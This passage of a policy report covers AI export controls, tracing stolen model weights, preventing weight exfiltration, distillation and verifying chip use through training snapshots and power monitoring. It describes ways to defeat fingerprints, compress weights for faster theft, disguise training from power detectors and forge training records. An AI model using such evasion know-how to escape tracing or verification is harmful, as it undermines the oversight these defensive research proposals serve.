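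Anthropic objected that the order did not specify the government's security concerns. The company said it supported a government power to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (AP, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). Two days later, a senior administration official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in responding to vulnerabilities in Fable 5 was to blame (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026).

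Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* attributes the order to a report, apparently from Amazon, that the model's safeguards could be bypassed. It calls the order arbitrary because the government had run no formal tests and had no agreed threshold for when a model was too dangerous to release. This criticism of the process seems right, even if the vulnerability was serious. Neither Anthropic nor an outside auditor could have checked in advance whether Fable 5 complied, because there was no standard to check it against.

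The order worked quickly, and anyone could confirm that Anthropic had obeyed by trying to use the models. Both advantages depended on Anthropic holding the only copies. If the company had published the weights that week, the department could have ordered it to take down the download page, but people who already had the file could have kept using it.

The legal basis for the 2026 order is also uncertain. The 2025 rule did not restrict access to models through interfaces, but the 2026 order required government permission for it. Just Security, an online law journal, argued that the administration could not impose a general licensing scheme for AI models without a law to support it, and that courts would quickly block any attempt to do so. Export law may offer a way round this problem, but that would require showing that a foreigner who asks a chatbot a question has received an export. That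 question remains open because Anthropic complied and the order lasted 18 days.

On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration's framework for testing models before release is officially voluntary, and officials reportedly completed it in August without publishing it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. In October, Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, also called the result a de facto licensing system.

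### China's draft of October 2026

China's export control catalogue lists technologies as either prohibited or restricted, and exporting restricted ones requires a licence. On 16 October 2026, two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 14 of the 40 would be prohibited and 26 restricted.

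The prohibited items include the core technology of large models trained on important sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure. These categories depend on what data a model was trained on and who uses it, so chip records and operation counts would not help an official apply them.

Putting a model that contains restricted technology on a server abroad would count as an export, but offering it to foreigners through a website, an app or a programming interface would not. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) suggests that this would let companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while the government monitored transfers of the technology itself. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt. Licensing would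 be simplified for new open-source exports and for Chinese companies that run their own computing centres overseas.

The law firm Hogan Lovells explains that, for restricted technologies in general, an exporter first obtains a letter of intent, then negotiates and signs the contract, and then applies for the licence within three years of the letter.

Under the new scheme, exporters have had to register certain transfers in advance since 16 October, while the ministries prepare the final list. Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics said the requirement included exports already under way, and pointed out that a control is usually not a ban (China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026)). Public comments closed on 15 November. The 2023 revision took a year from draft to final version, judging by the dates in Covington's *China Revises Catalogue of Technologies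 Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2023), so registration could continue for some time.

Registration may be the most useful part of the draft for safety, because it would give the government a partial registry of weights, showing which companies have sent which models abroad. The registry would contain only the transfers that exporters chose to report, and foreign inspectors would presumably not see it. The commerce ministry gives misuse as one reason for the controls, and mentions systems that can write and modify malicious software by themselves.

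| | Category 4E091 (2025) | Order to Anthropic (June 2026) | China's draft (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Closed weights | Two named models | 23 AI technologies |
| What triggers it | 10²⁶ training operations, or more as open models improve | A decision by officials | A description of the technology, its data or its use |
| Published technology | Exempt | Neither model was open | Exempt if already public |
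| Queries from abroad | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Foreign employees of domestic developers | Exempt | Covered | No stated rule |

### Applying a threshold before a test

Export controls on dangerous models would ideally use a capability threshold, but a developer can export a model before anyone has measured its capabilities. The weights exist from the first day of training, and developers save copies as training proceeds. If a company trains one model in two countries at once, information about the weights crosses the border throughout training.

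A compute threshold avoids this problem because a developer can count operations as training proceeds. But it can treat almost equally capable models differently. A cluster of 100,000 H100s takes about 29 days to pass 10²⁶ operations, so 4E091 would have required a licence to export the copy saved on the 30th day but not the one saved on the 28th.

The threshold was also poorly suited to the stated danger. BIS gave the example of a model trained on chemical or biological data that could help amateurs make weapons. The 2023 executive order's threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower. A specialised model trained with 10²⁴ operations could have posed the danger BIS described without needing a licence.

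Exporters would mostly have measured training compute themselves. A company could classify its own model, or ask BIS or two expert bodies, the AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, for an opinion. Self-classification is normal in export control and works reasonably well for goods that an inspector can later examine. But an inspector can't tell from a file of weights exactly how many operations went into training the model, so BIS would have had to rely on the developer's logs or estimate an upper limit from the number of chips and how long they ran.

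The comparison with open models was harder still because the rule referred to "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks" without naming any. Developers often lead on some tests and trail on others, so whether a model needed a licence could depend on which tests were chosen. General benchmarks are also a poor measure of specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

A workable rule would probably combine the two kinds of threshold. All closed weights above a compute threshold would stay in approved facilities until someone had tested the model, and those that proved harmless could then leave. This would delay some safe exports while the tests ran. The rule would also work only if the tests found dangers in time, but the government became worried about Fable 5 after its release.

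### Defining training code and algorithms

A training method can be as valuable as the weights. If a developer finds a way to train equally good models with a third of the usual computation, anyone who learns the method can use 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model that used to take 10²⁶. The resulting weights would fall below the 4E091 threshold.

BIS left code and algorithms out of 4E091 because it said basic designs and supporting code were often public or fairly easy to reconstruct. But it also said that secret improvements in algorithms helped closed models outperform open ones. The rule protected these secrets only at data centres that had to meet the security conditions, which required them to guard "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training" as carefully as weights.

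A broader control would have to define what technology it covers. Export law usually defines controlled technology by its connection to a controlled product, for instance as the information required to develop or produce it. This works for a jet engine, whose drawings are specific to that engine. But the same code often trains both frontier models and small ones, so a broad definition would cover routine software, while a narrow one might cover only a few settings. Regulators could instead control any method that saves more than a certain amount of computation, but the developer might not know how much a method saves until after a large and expensive trial.

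Algorithms are also easier to move than a trillion weights, because a researcher can remember an idea and take it to a new employer. To stop this, the government would have to restrict conversations between colleagues and apply the deemed-export rules to foreign staff. BIS chose not to apply those rules even to weights. China's draft refers to "core technologies" of certain models, and companies won't be able to tell what they may share until they know what "core" means.

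### Publication

American export regulations generally don't apply to information that is already available to the public. Under 4E091, a developer would have needed a licence to put one copy of its weights in a well-guarded data centre owned by an Indian company, and BIS would probably have refused the application. But the developer could have published the same weights for everyone in the world without a licence.

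BIS left open-weight models out of its controls in January 2025 because it knew of none trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and judged that their benefits to small companies and safety researchers outweighed the risks "for now". It promised to watch for changes. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the administration's 2026 framework also leaves open models out, and quotes a lobbyist as saying that the framework was never the right tool for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen.

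Publication abroad weakens an American control even if every American company complies. If a Chinese developer publishes a model as good as a closed American one, requiring a licence for the American weights no longer keeps that level of ability from anyone. The moving threshold in 4E091 reflected this. If open models trailed the best closed ones by eight months, the control would be useful for about eight months for each closed model. Defenders could use that time to fix software that the model can attack. But a safety regulator may have more reason to worry about a dangerous model once it is open, which is when the export control would lapse.

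The regulator would therefore need a power to stop publication. In the United States, that would raise a constitutional problem.

### Code as speech

The main precedent comes from encryption. In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Posting it on the internet counted as export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued to be able to publish an encryption program he had written, and in 1999 two of three judges on a federal appeals court agreed that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment. They held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to one another. They also found that the rules were a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it happens, and gave officials almost unlimited discretion without adequate court review.

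*Bernstein* is a weaker precedent than its reputation suggests. The judges stressed that their ruling was narrow and did not cover all software. The court then withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its export rules in 2000 and the rehearing never took place.

Other courts have let the government regulate code more freely. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a different appeals court agreed that source code is protected speech, but said that the government may regulate what the code does if the regulation serves an important interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third court upheld an order that barred a website from posting a program for unlocking DVDs. The judges reasoned that the order targeted the program's function, not any idea it expressed.

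Weights have a weaker claim to protection than Bernstein's program. People write source code partly for others to read, whereas a computer produces weights and almost nobody can read them. Someone who publishes weights could reply that researchers study them and that sharing them is part of scientific debate. A court might accept this and still uphold a restriction under the *Junger* test if the government showed that the particular model could cause serious harm.

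Papers and training code are much closer to what Bernstein wanted to publish. Requiring a licence for a paper about a better training method would restrict the idea itself, so the government would find it hard to argue that it was regulating only a function. The 1990s rules allowed the export of encryption code printed in a book but not the same code on a disk, a distinction the judges in Bernstein's case found hard to justify. A modern rule that exempted papers but controlled the matching code would be open to the same objection.

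The judges in *Bernstein* objected to officials who could refuse a licence for almost any reason, and an order like the one in June 2026 would be open to the same criticism if it stopped a developer from publishing weights. A licensing process with a published threshold, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal would make a control on weights easier to defend in court, and would give developers a standard to meet that an auditor could check.

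## Tracing copies of model weights

An official enforcing a rule about a particular model's weights has to recognise that model even after somebody has altered the file. Sometimes the official can open the suspect file, but often they can only put questions to the model through a website. Methods for identifying a model differ in the access they require.

| Method | Needed from the suspect model | Needed from the original developer |
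|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file | The registered hash |
| Watermark in the weights | The file | The secret pattern |
| Watermark in the answers | Answers | The secret questions and replies |
| Comparison of weights | The file | The original weights |
| Training-order test | The probabilities it gives to chosen texts | The training data, in order |
| Multiple-choice test | Answers | The original model, to select the questions |

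### Recognising an exact copy

A cryptographic hash is a short string that a standard program computes from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method produces 64 characters for a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash. A developer could therefore register a model's hash without handing over the weights. If an inspector later computes the same hash from a file in the developer's data centre, that file is identical to the registered one.

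Changing one weight gives a completely different hash, so a thief can avoid a match in seconds. Honest developers change their files too, for example by rounding the weights to make the model run faster, and each approved version would need its own recorded hash. Hashes can therefore help an owner show that a file is unchanged, but they are not useful for finding stolen copies. An operator could also hash one file and run another, so checking a working server requires attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about what it is running.

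### Recognising an altered copy

*Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of tracing methods, lists the usual ways of altering a model: fine-tuning (further training), quantisation (storing each weight with fewer bits), pruning (removing parts) and merging (combining the weights of several models).

A developer can prepare for these changes by planting a watermark, also called a fingerprint. This may be a faint pattern in the weights, or a secret question that the model has learned to answer oddly. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), most marked models kept their marks almost perfectly after fine-tuning on two public datasets, and the marks also survived quantisation. Merging is a greater threat to these marks. *EverTracer* (2025) warns that merging can erase planted marks and still produce a useful model, although EverTracer's own marks resisted merging better than earlier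 ones.

A mark is less likely to survive an opponent trying to remove it than ordinary changes to the model. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) designed attacks that a dishonest company hosting the model could use. The attacks completely defeated ten recent fingerprinting schemes while keeping the models useful.

An examiner who has both weight files can check whether one model was copied from the other without relying on a planted mark. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) does this by comparing the order of the units inside each layer of the two neural networks. That order depends on the random numbers from which training starts, so two models trained separately would have similar units in the same positions only by chance. Fine-tuning adjusts each unit without moving it, so a fine-tuned copy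 keeps the original order.

The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, then measures how closely the pairs follow the original order. With only ten units, two unrelated models would line up perfectly by chance about once in 3.6 million tries. Real layers have thousands of units, so a perfect chance match is far less likely. Zhu and colleagues applied the test to 21 models and correctly identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible ones. One of the models had been trained on another 750 billion tokens (word fragments) after its developers copied it from Meta's Llama 2. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was derived from Llama 2.

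A thief could hide the match by shuffling the model's units, which leaves its outputs unchanged. A second version of the test realigns the units before comparing them, and it still identified related models after the researchers retrained whole layers from scratch. This version has no mathematical guarantee against false alarms, but it worked as intended on 141 pairs of unrelated models.

*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) describes another method, which gave near-maximum similarity scores to every fine-tuned model it was tested on. Two methods based on the weights themselves gave some of those models clearly lower scores.

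### Testing a model through its answers

A company running a stolen model is unlikely to hand over the weights, but it may let customers ask the model questions. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) rely on the fact that related models make the same mistakes. They select 40 multiple-choice questions on which the known model strongly prefers a wrong answer that an unrelated model rarely picks, then ask the suspect model these questions. When the known model was Qwen-2.5-7B, its chat version chose the same answer on 39 of the 40. An unrelated Qwen model matched on 10, the number expected from random guessing among four options.

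Across 770 pairs of models, the method identified 87.8% of the related pairs while wrongly flagging 1% of the unrelated ones. The related models included fine-tuned, merged, quantised and distilled versions. At the same false positive rate, four earlier methods identified between 7% and 19% of the related pairs.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) introduced one of those four methods. In its own trials on more than 600 models, the method identified 80% to 90% of derived models, and 90% to 95% of the matches it reported were correct. Much of the gap between these results and those of Zhang and colleagues seems to come from how the models were prompted. Zhang and colleagues often gave the known model plain text to complete but prompted the suspect model as a chatbot. When they used plain text for both, the best earlier method identified 81.6%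 of derived models and their own identified 89.8%. A regulator would need error rates measured under the conditions it expects to meet.

Even a 1% false alarm rate is high for a search. If a regulator screened 10,000 models, of which 10 secretly derived from a stolen one, it would catch about nine of the 10 and wrongly flag about 100 others. Zhang and colleagues advise against making an accusation based on a match alone. They also assumed that the suspect model's owner would not try to evade the test. An owner who knew where the questions came from could retrain the model to answer them differently.

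The evidence can be stronger if the developer has a record of the order in which the model saw its training data. Models remember recent training text slightly better than older text, so *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a suspect model recalls text better the later it appeared in the known model's training. For all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models, this pattern was so strong that an unrelated model would match it at most about once in 100 million tries.

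The guarantee holds only if the developer shuffled its data before training. The examiner also needs the probability that the suspect model gives to each training text. If the company shows only the model's answers, the examiner has to estimate these probabilities. Researchers have so far tried both kinds of test on models with at most 14 billion weights, compared with a trillion in this report's example of a large model.

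### Keeping the file from leaving

Preventing the theft of model weights is easier than tracing a stolen copy, partly because the files are so large. At 10 gigabits per second, a thief could send out the one-terabyte file of a trillion-weight model in about 13 minutes. If the developer limits the outgoing connection to 1 megabit per second, the transfer takes about 93 days, which gives defenders much longer to notice it.

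Compression reduces this margin. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out that a thief can use a compressed model that runs badly, as long as further training can repair it. They shrank a model of 1.5 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, then retrained it on about 0.01% as much text as its developers had used. Its accuracy on a standard knowledge test fell by only 1.6%. They also suggest that 0.1 bits per weight might be enough for a model of 70 billion weights.

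| Bits per weight | Time at 10 gigabits per second | Time at 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13 minutes | 93 days |
| 1.15 | 2 minutes | 13 days |
| 0.1 | 10 seconds | 28 hours |

If the defenders have a 1% chance of noticing the theft each day, the thief has a 39% chance of finishing a 93-day transfer but an 88% chance of finishing a 13-day one. The last row is speculative because it is based on how closely the compressed weights resembled the originals, not on a test of the repaired model. A 7-billion-weight model that the researchers compressed to 1.52 bits per weight and retrained on much less text scored only 48.5% on the knowledge test, where guessing scores 25%. Still, a developer that bases its limit on the size of the uncompressed file is probably setting it too high.

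The limit also has to be high enough to serve customers. At 200 bytes of text per second for each conversation, 1 megabit per second is enough for 625 conversations. A million conversations need 1.6 gigabits per second, which could carry the uncompressed file in 83 minutes. Theft would take longer if the developer inspected outgoing traffic, because the thief would have to hide the data inside normal-looking answers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for hardware that enforces the limit even if attackers control the software, but notes that this approach assumes the model is much larger than the outputs it has to send.

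*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) proposes a way to serve many customers while strictly limiting how much data the strongest model can send out. The strongest model would send only very short answers to questions from a weaker model, which would write the full replies. This works because text compresses much better than weights do.

Developers can also keep the weights encrypted on disk and let the processor decrypt them only in a sealed area that the machine's administrators can't read. Anyone who copies the disk then also needs the key to read the weights. The developer can split the key among five employees, so that releasing it takes any three of them, and record each release in a log that none of them can edit alone. A regulator could use the log to see who approved each copy and for which machine, but the log would miss copies made before the controls were in place. According to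 *Security*, a talk on the research group FAR.AI's website, weights have sometimes been stored on researchers' own computers and laptops.

### RAND's security levels

The usual scale for these defences comes from a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They identified 38 ways to attack a developer and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from a co-author's company. They then defined five security levels as preliminary benchmarks. A developer at SL1 can stop amateurs, and one at SL3 can stop criminal syndicates or insiders. SL5 is meant to withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. The 2026 standard is a first attempt to turn SL5 into detailed requirements for data centres.

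Outsiders know little about which level frontier developers now meet. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk gave a personal estimate because the information was "not publicly stated anywhere". Unless a developer publicly claims a level, an outside auditor has no claim to confirm.

Guarding the weights also leaves other secrets exposed, such as how to train a model. RAND notes in a follow-up report that a developer can keep weights in one secure place, but training knowledge is spread across code, documents, conversations and people.

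### Distillation

A rival can acquire much of a model's ability without taking its weights. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers to many questions and trains another model to imitate them. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. A rival that distills somebody else's model leaves the original file in place, with the same hash, and produces a new file with different weights.

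In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had collected nearly 29 million since April, according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) put Alibaba's total for May to July at more than 151 million.

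At an average of 5,000 bytes each, 151 million exchanges would total about 755 gigabytes, not much less than the terabyte file in the earlier example. Limiting outbound data helps little here, because the service exists to send these answers.

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and the counts come from its own investigation. However, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made similar accusations against six Chinese companies in a joint advisory of September 2026, and described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime and who replied that distillation is common across the industry and that the accusations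 were meant to hold China back. Both points may be true, but they don't answer the charge about fraudulent accounts. It is harder to establish how much of the Chinese models' ability came from Claude.

The main safety problem is that a model's abilities can spread without its safeguards. Anthropic found in its own research that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the exchanges used to train it contain little about those subjects. Claude's safeguards against helping with such tasks don't carry over. A regulator that had tested and licensed the original model would still have to find and test the distilled one.

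Derivation tests offer limited help. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent because it started from its own random weights. A multiple-choice test might detect mistakes that two models share, but it tests whichever model is answering, which may not be the one the provider names. Anthropic reports that Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and presented the replies as coming from its own model, Kimi. An examiner who questioned "Kimi" during that period might have concluded that Moonshot had stolen Claude's weights.

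Customer records are a better place to look, since distillation on this scale takes millions of requests. The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend that AI companies watch for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits, and share what they find with one another and with cloud providers. But a company that buys transcripts second-hand won't appear in these records. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought conversations with Claude from resellers that had logged them from their own customers.

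### Proving how many copies exist

If a developer declares three copies of a model, each in an approved data centre, an inspector can compute the hash of each file, check that the file is encrypted, and compare the access log with the declaration. Passing these checks would be good evidence that the three known copies are the registered model and that the developer is guarding them.

Proving that no other copy exists is much harder. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so checking an inventory would not reveal a stolen copy the way it would reveal a missing chip. Tests that work by querying a model also cannot detect a copy stored on a disconnected drive. Researchers could examine Miqu-70B, for example, only because someone had leaked it.

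The developer could come closer to proving it by metering every outgoing connection from the first day of training. If the total stayed below the size of the smallest useful compressed file, nobody could have sent a complete copy out over the network. At 1.15 bits per weight, a trillion-weight model takes up about 144 gigabytes. A service with a million simultaneous conversations would send that much in 12 minutes, so the method suits a model still in internal testing better than one on public sale. Metering also wouldn't detect an employee carrying the file out on a portable drive.

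## Checking remotely what chips are used for

A verifier who has located 10,000 chips must still find out what they have been computing. The developer has good reason not to show its work, because its weights, data and code are valuable and could be stolen. Several proposals would let the verifier check particular facts about the work without seeing the rest. The simplest proposals start with records that cloud companies already keep.

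### What cloud providers can report

A cloud provider bills by the hour, so it knows how many chips each customer rents and for how long. A regulator can use those figures to estimate the largest training run the customer could have completed. At 40% of capacity, 4,000 H100s rented for a year deliver about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A reporting rule would require the provider to confirm who the customer is and to tell the regulator when a rental passes a set size. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight international proposals and found that five include reports on the use of computing power, but only two would require providers to identify their customers.

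Rental records don't show what the customer computed. A developer could also stay under the limit by renting from several providers, as it could under the November 2026 rule on remote access. The regulator could set a lower reporting level and add up each customer's rentals, but this fails if the developer rents under several names. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites an argument that regulators could still detect such splitting if each provider could tell which of its machines were training models.

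The United States proposed both kinds of rule in 2024. In January, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report certain large training runs by them. In September, it proposed requiring American developers to submit regular reports. It had finalised neither rule when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind them in January 2025. The remote access rule doesn't replace them, because it doesn't require anyone to report what they train.

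Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that training a model has used or will use more than 10²⁵ FLOP. When a company such as Google trains on its own chips, there are no bills from an outside cloud provider to check its report against, so a verifier needs evidence from the chips themselves.

### Snapshots, training records and reruns

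Shavit proposed a way to collect this evidence in 2023. During training, each chip holds part of the model's weights in its memory. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would pause the work, copy those weights to the owner's storage and compute a hash of them. The chip would keep the hash or send a signed copy to a server. If the timing were predictable, the owner could load harmless weights just before each snapshot.

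The developer would also keep a record of every training run. It would contain the training data in the order they were used, the settings, the random numbers from which training started, and full copies of the weights saved at intervals. At first, the verifier would receive only hashes of this record.

Every month or so, the verifier would choose some of the owner's chips at random and read the hashes stored on them, either at the data centre or at a neutral site. For each hash, the developer would have to identify the training record that accounts for it. A set of weights results from particular data and settings, so to hide a run, the developer would have to invent a different, believable record that led to the same billions of weights.

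The two sides would then test the record on a "trusted cluster", a small group of machines that both trust, with no outside connection. The developer loads the real record, and the cluster checks that it matches the hashes. The verifier then picks two consecutive copies of the weights. The cluster starts from the earlier copy, repeats the recorded training steps and checks that the result is close to the later copy.

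If a developer saved 1,000 copies of a model during a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and the verifier reran ten of the segments between them, the reruns would take 10²⁴ FLOP, or 1% of the original computation. They would still occupy a trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s for 29 days. If the model had a trillion weights, the saved copies would fill at least a petabyte.

Once the verifier accepts the record, the same cluster can check it against the rules. It can add up the computation, search the data for forbidden material, or test the finished model for dangerous abilities, and release only the result. Because it can test the model's abilities, which rental records and power meters can't do, Shavit's scheme could support a capability threshold as well as a compute threshold, if there is a good test for the ability.

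### How many chips to sample

The verifier doesn't need to examine every chip, because one incriminating snapshot is enough. Shavit's formula for the number of chips to check in each inspection period is

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − (H ÷ aTC) × (1 − e^(−f·Tₘ)))] × (Tₘ ÷ T)

where

- s is the number of chips to check per period,
- p is the chance of catching the run,
- H is the size of run that the rule covers, in FLOP,
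- a is the number of FLOP one chip can perform in a day,
- T is the length of the run in days,
- C is the number of chips the owner has,
- f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day,
- Tₘ is the length of an inspection period in days.

The term H ÷ aTC is the share of the owner's chips that the run needs. The term in e is the chance that a chip takes at least one snapshot during an inspection period.

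Take an owner with 100,000 H100s and a forbidden run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP spread over a year. An H100 can perform about 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day, so the run needs at least

9.9 × 10²⁴ ÷ (8.64 × 10¹⁹ × 365) ≈ 314 chips,

or 0.314% of the owner's stock. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average and inspections are 30 days apart, a chip has a 95% chance of holding one. Each random check therefore has a 0.298% chance of finding evidence. For a 90% chance of catching the run, the verifier needs

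ln(0.1) ÷ ln(1 − 0.00298) ≈ 771 checks in the year,

or about 64 a month. This is a cautious figure because it assumes that the chips never wait for data. At 40% of capacity the run would need 785 chips, and 308 checks a year would be enough.

The guarantee applies only to runs that reach twice the limit. A snapshot from the first 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP doesn't prove that a run broke the limit, since the developer could have stopped there. A verifier who wants to catch runs that reach the limit can put half the limit into the formula, which roughly doubles the number of checks.

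The scheme also seems practical on a world scale. For a stock of 60 million H100s and a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per run, the formula gives about 46,000 checks a year. Shavit assumes that one inspector can examine 1,000 chips a year, so this would take 46 inspectors, compared with about 280 at the IAEA. Lowering the limit to 10²⁵ FLOP would take ten times as many inspectors.

These figures assume that every chip runs the snapshot firmware. Many AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no simple way for the firmware to distinguish this work from training. Until there is one, some chips would have to be exempt, and the verifier could check only the rest.

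### Forged records and calculations that don't repeat

Shavit's plan is strong in its sampling but weak in its test of the training record. The test builds on "proof of learning", a method for showing that someone trained the model they claim to own. Other researchers have already forged records that passed early versions of proof of learning. Shavit's version has to withstand a stronger opponent, because a developer hiding a run knows the true record and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the training.

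One defence is to have the chips store a hash of the developer's data and settings before training starts. This commits the developer to them before any snapshots exist, so it can't tailor a false record to the snapshots later. Verifiers could also keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does. Shavit left a provably secure test as an open problem.

Committing to the training data in advance doesn't work for reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a model's reasoning and programming. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring attempts more likely. These attempts are the training data, so the developer can't hash them until the model has produced them. The developer could instead commit to each batch of attempts as it appears, though this would make the record larger. The verifier could then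 rerun some of the attempts as well as some of the weight adjustments.

Rounding can also prevent an honest rerun from matching the original exactly (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, *Hawkeye*, 2026). A chip keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the chip adds the two fours first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. Different GPUs, or the same GPU on a different schedule, may add in different orders.

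If a verifier accepts results that are merely close, a cheat can hide small changes within the permitted error. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) describes how to check inference for exact matches instead. It found that two widely used programs for running language models give repeatable results without slower settings. The auditor has to know exactly how the operator ran the work, and the software must avoid operations whose order depends on which part of the chip finishes first. Cankaya also reproduced results from several Nvidia GPUs down to the last bit by imitating their rounding in software. An auditor can use the rounding errors to identify which hardware and software produced an answer. The result covers inference only, so reruns of training still need a margin for error.

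### Telling training from inference by power use

Some rules can be checked with less detailed information. If a data centre is permitted only to run models for customers (inference), the verifier just has to detect training, which draws power in a different pattern. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, pause to exchange results, update the weights and begin again, about once a second. Power use during inference is less regular because customers' requests arrive at all times and vary in length.

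Rahman and Tajdari used the sensors already built into Nvidia chips to classify what the chips were running, which adds nothing to the running time. Their classifier was 98% accurate across nine types of GPU, but its detection rate fell to 43% against the most effective disguise they tried. The verifier also has to trust that nobody has altered the readings, because they come from the operator's own chips.

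A probe clamped around the power cable avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used one to record an H200 while it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. From five seconds of data, their method distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. They then disguised training as inference in four ways. A version of the detector hardened against other disguises caught at least 99% of the training in three cases. In the fourth, it caught 48% to 88% until they added a second test that looked for weight updates.

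The designers of such a classifier have to anticipate how people will cheat. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead trained a detector only on permitted work, so that it flags anything else. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five ways new to the detector. When training alternated with inference, it caught all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

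At that false alarm rate, a site with 100,000 GPUs would have more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. The verifier would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips raising them together, as they would in a large training run. Kimpson's test model had only 168 million weights, and the simulated cheats did not adapt to the detector.

The recording of permitted work is another weak point. If it omits some of the operator's legitimate work, the alarm sounds almost constantly and the verifier knows to fix it. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the detector can learn to accept training. In one of Kimpson's tests, training in about 5% of the recording used to set the alarm level made the detector miss a hidden training run completely, with no sign that anything was wrong.

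Putting a probe on every GPU would also take millions of probes. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studied a single meter on a whole facility's power supply, which would need to take only two readings a second. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false alarm rate. The researchers also tried eight ways of hiding the training rhythm. The best hid up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but the meter still caught at least 87% of the runs within a day.

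In small training experiments, the best method of hiding training also raised the computing needed for an equally good model by 93% to 267%. If the same held for a large run, 10,000 H100s that could normally reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 289 days would need between 558 and 1,061 days to train an equivalent model. These results are encouraging, but none of them come from a real data centre. The meter also detects any regular rhythm, so other machinery with a similar cycle can set it off. An operator with enough battery storage could smooth out the rhythm completely.

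Even a perfect classifier would leave most safety questions open. It could show that a company was training a model, but not whether the company had permission to train it. Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to distinguish from inference, because a developer can spend much of the computation having the model attempt tasks, which is inference. A site that appears to be serving customers could be producing training data for a model elsewhere.

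### Recording and limiting the data that chips exchange

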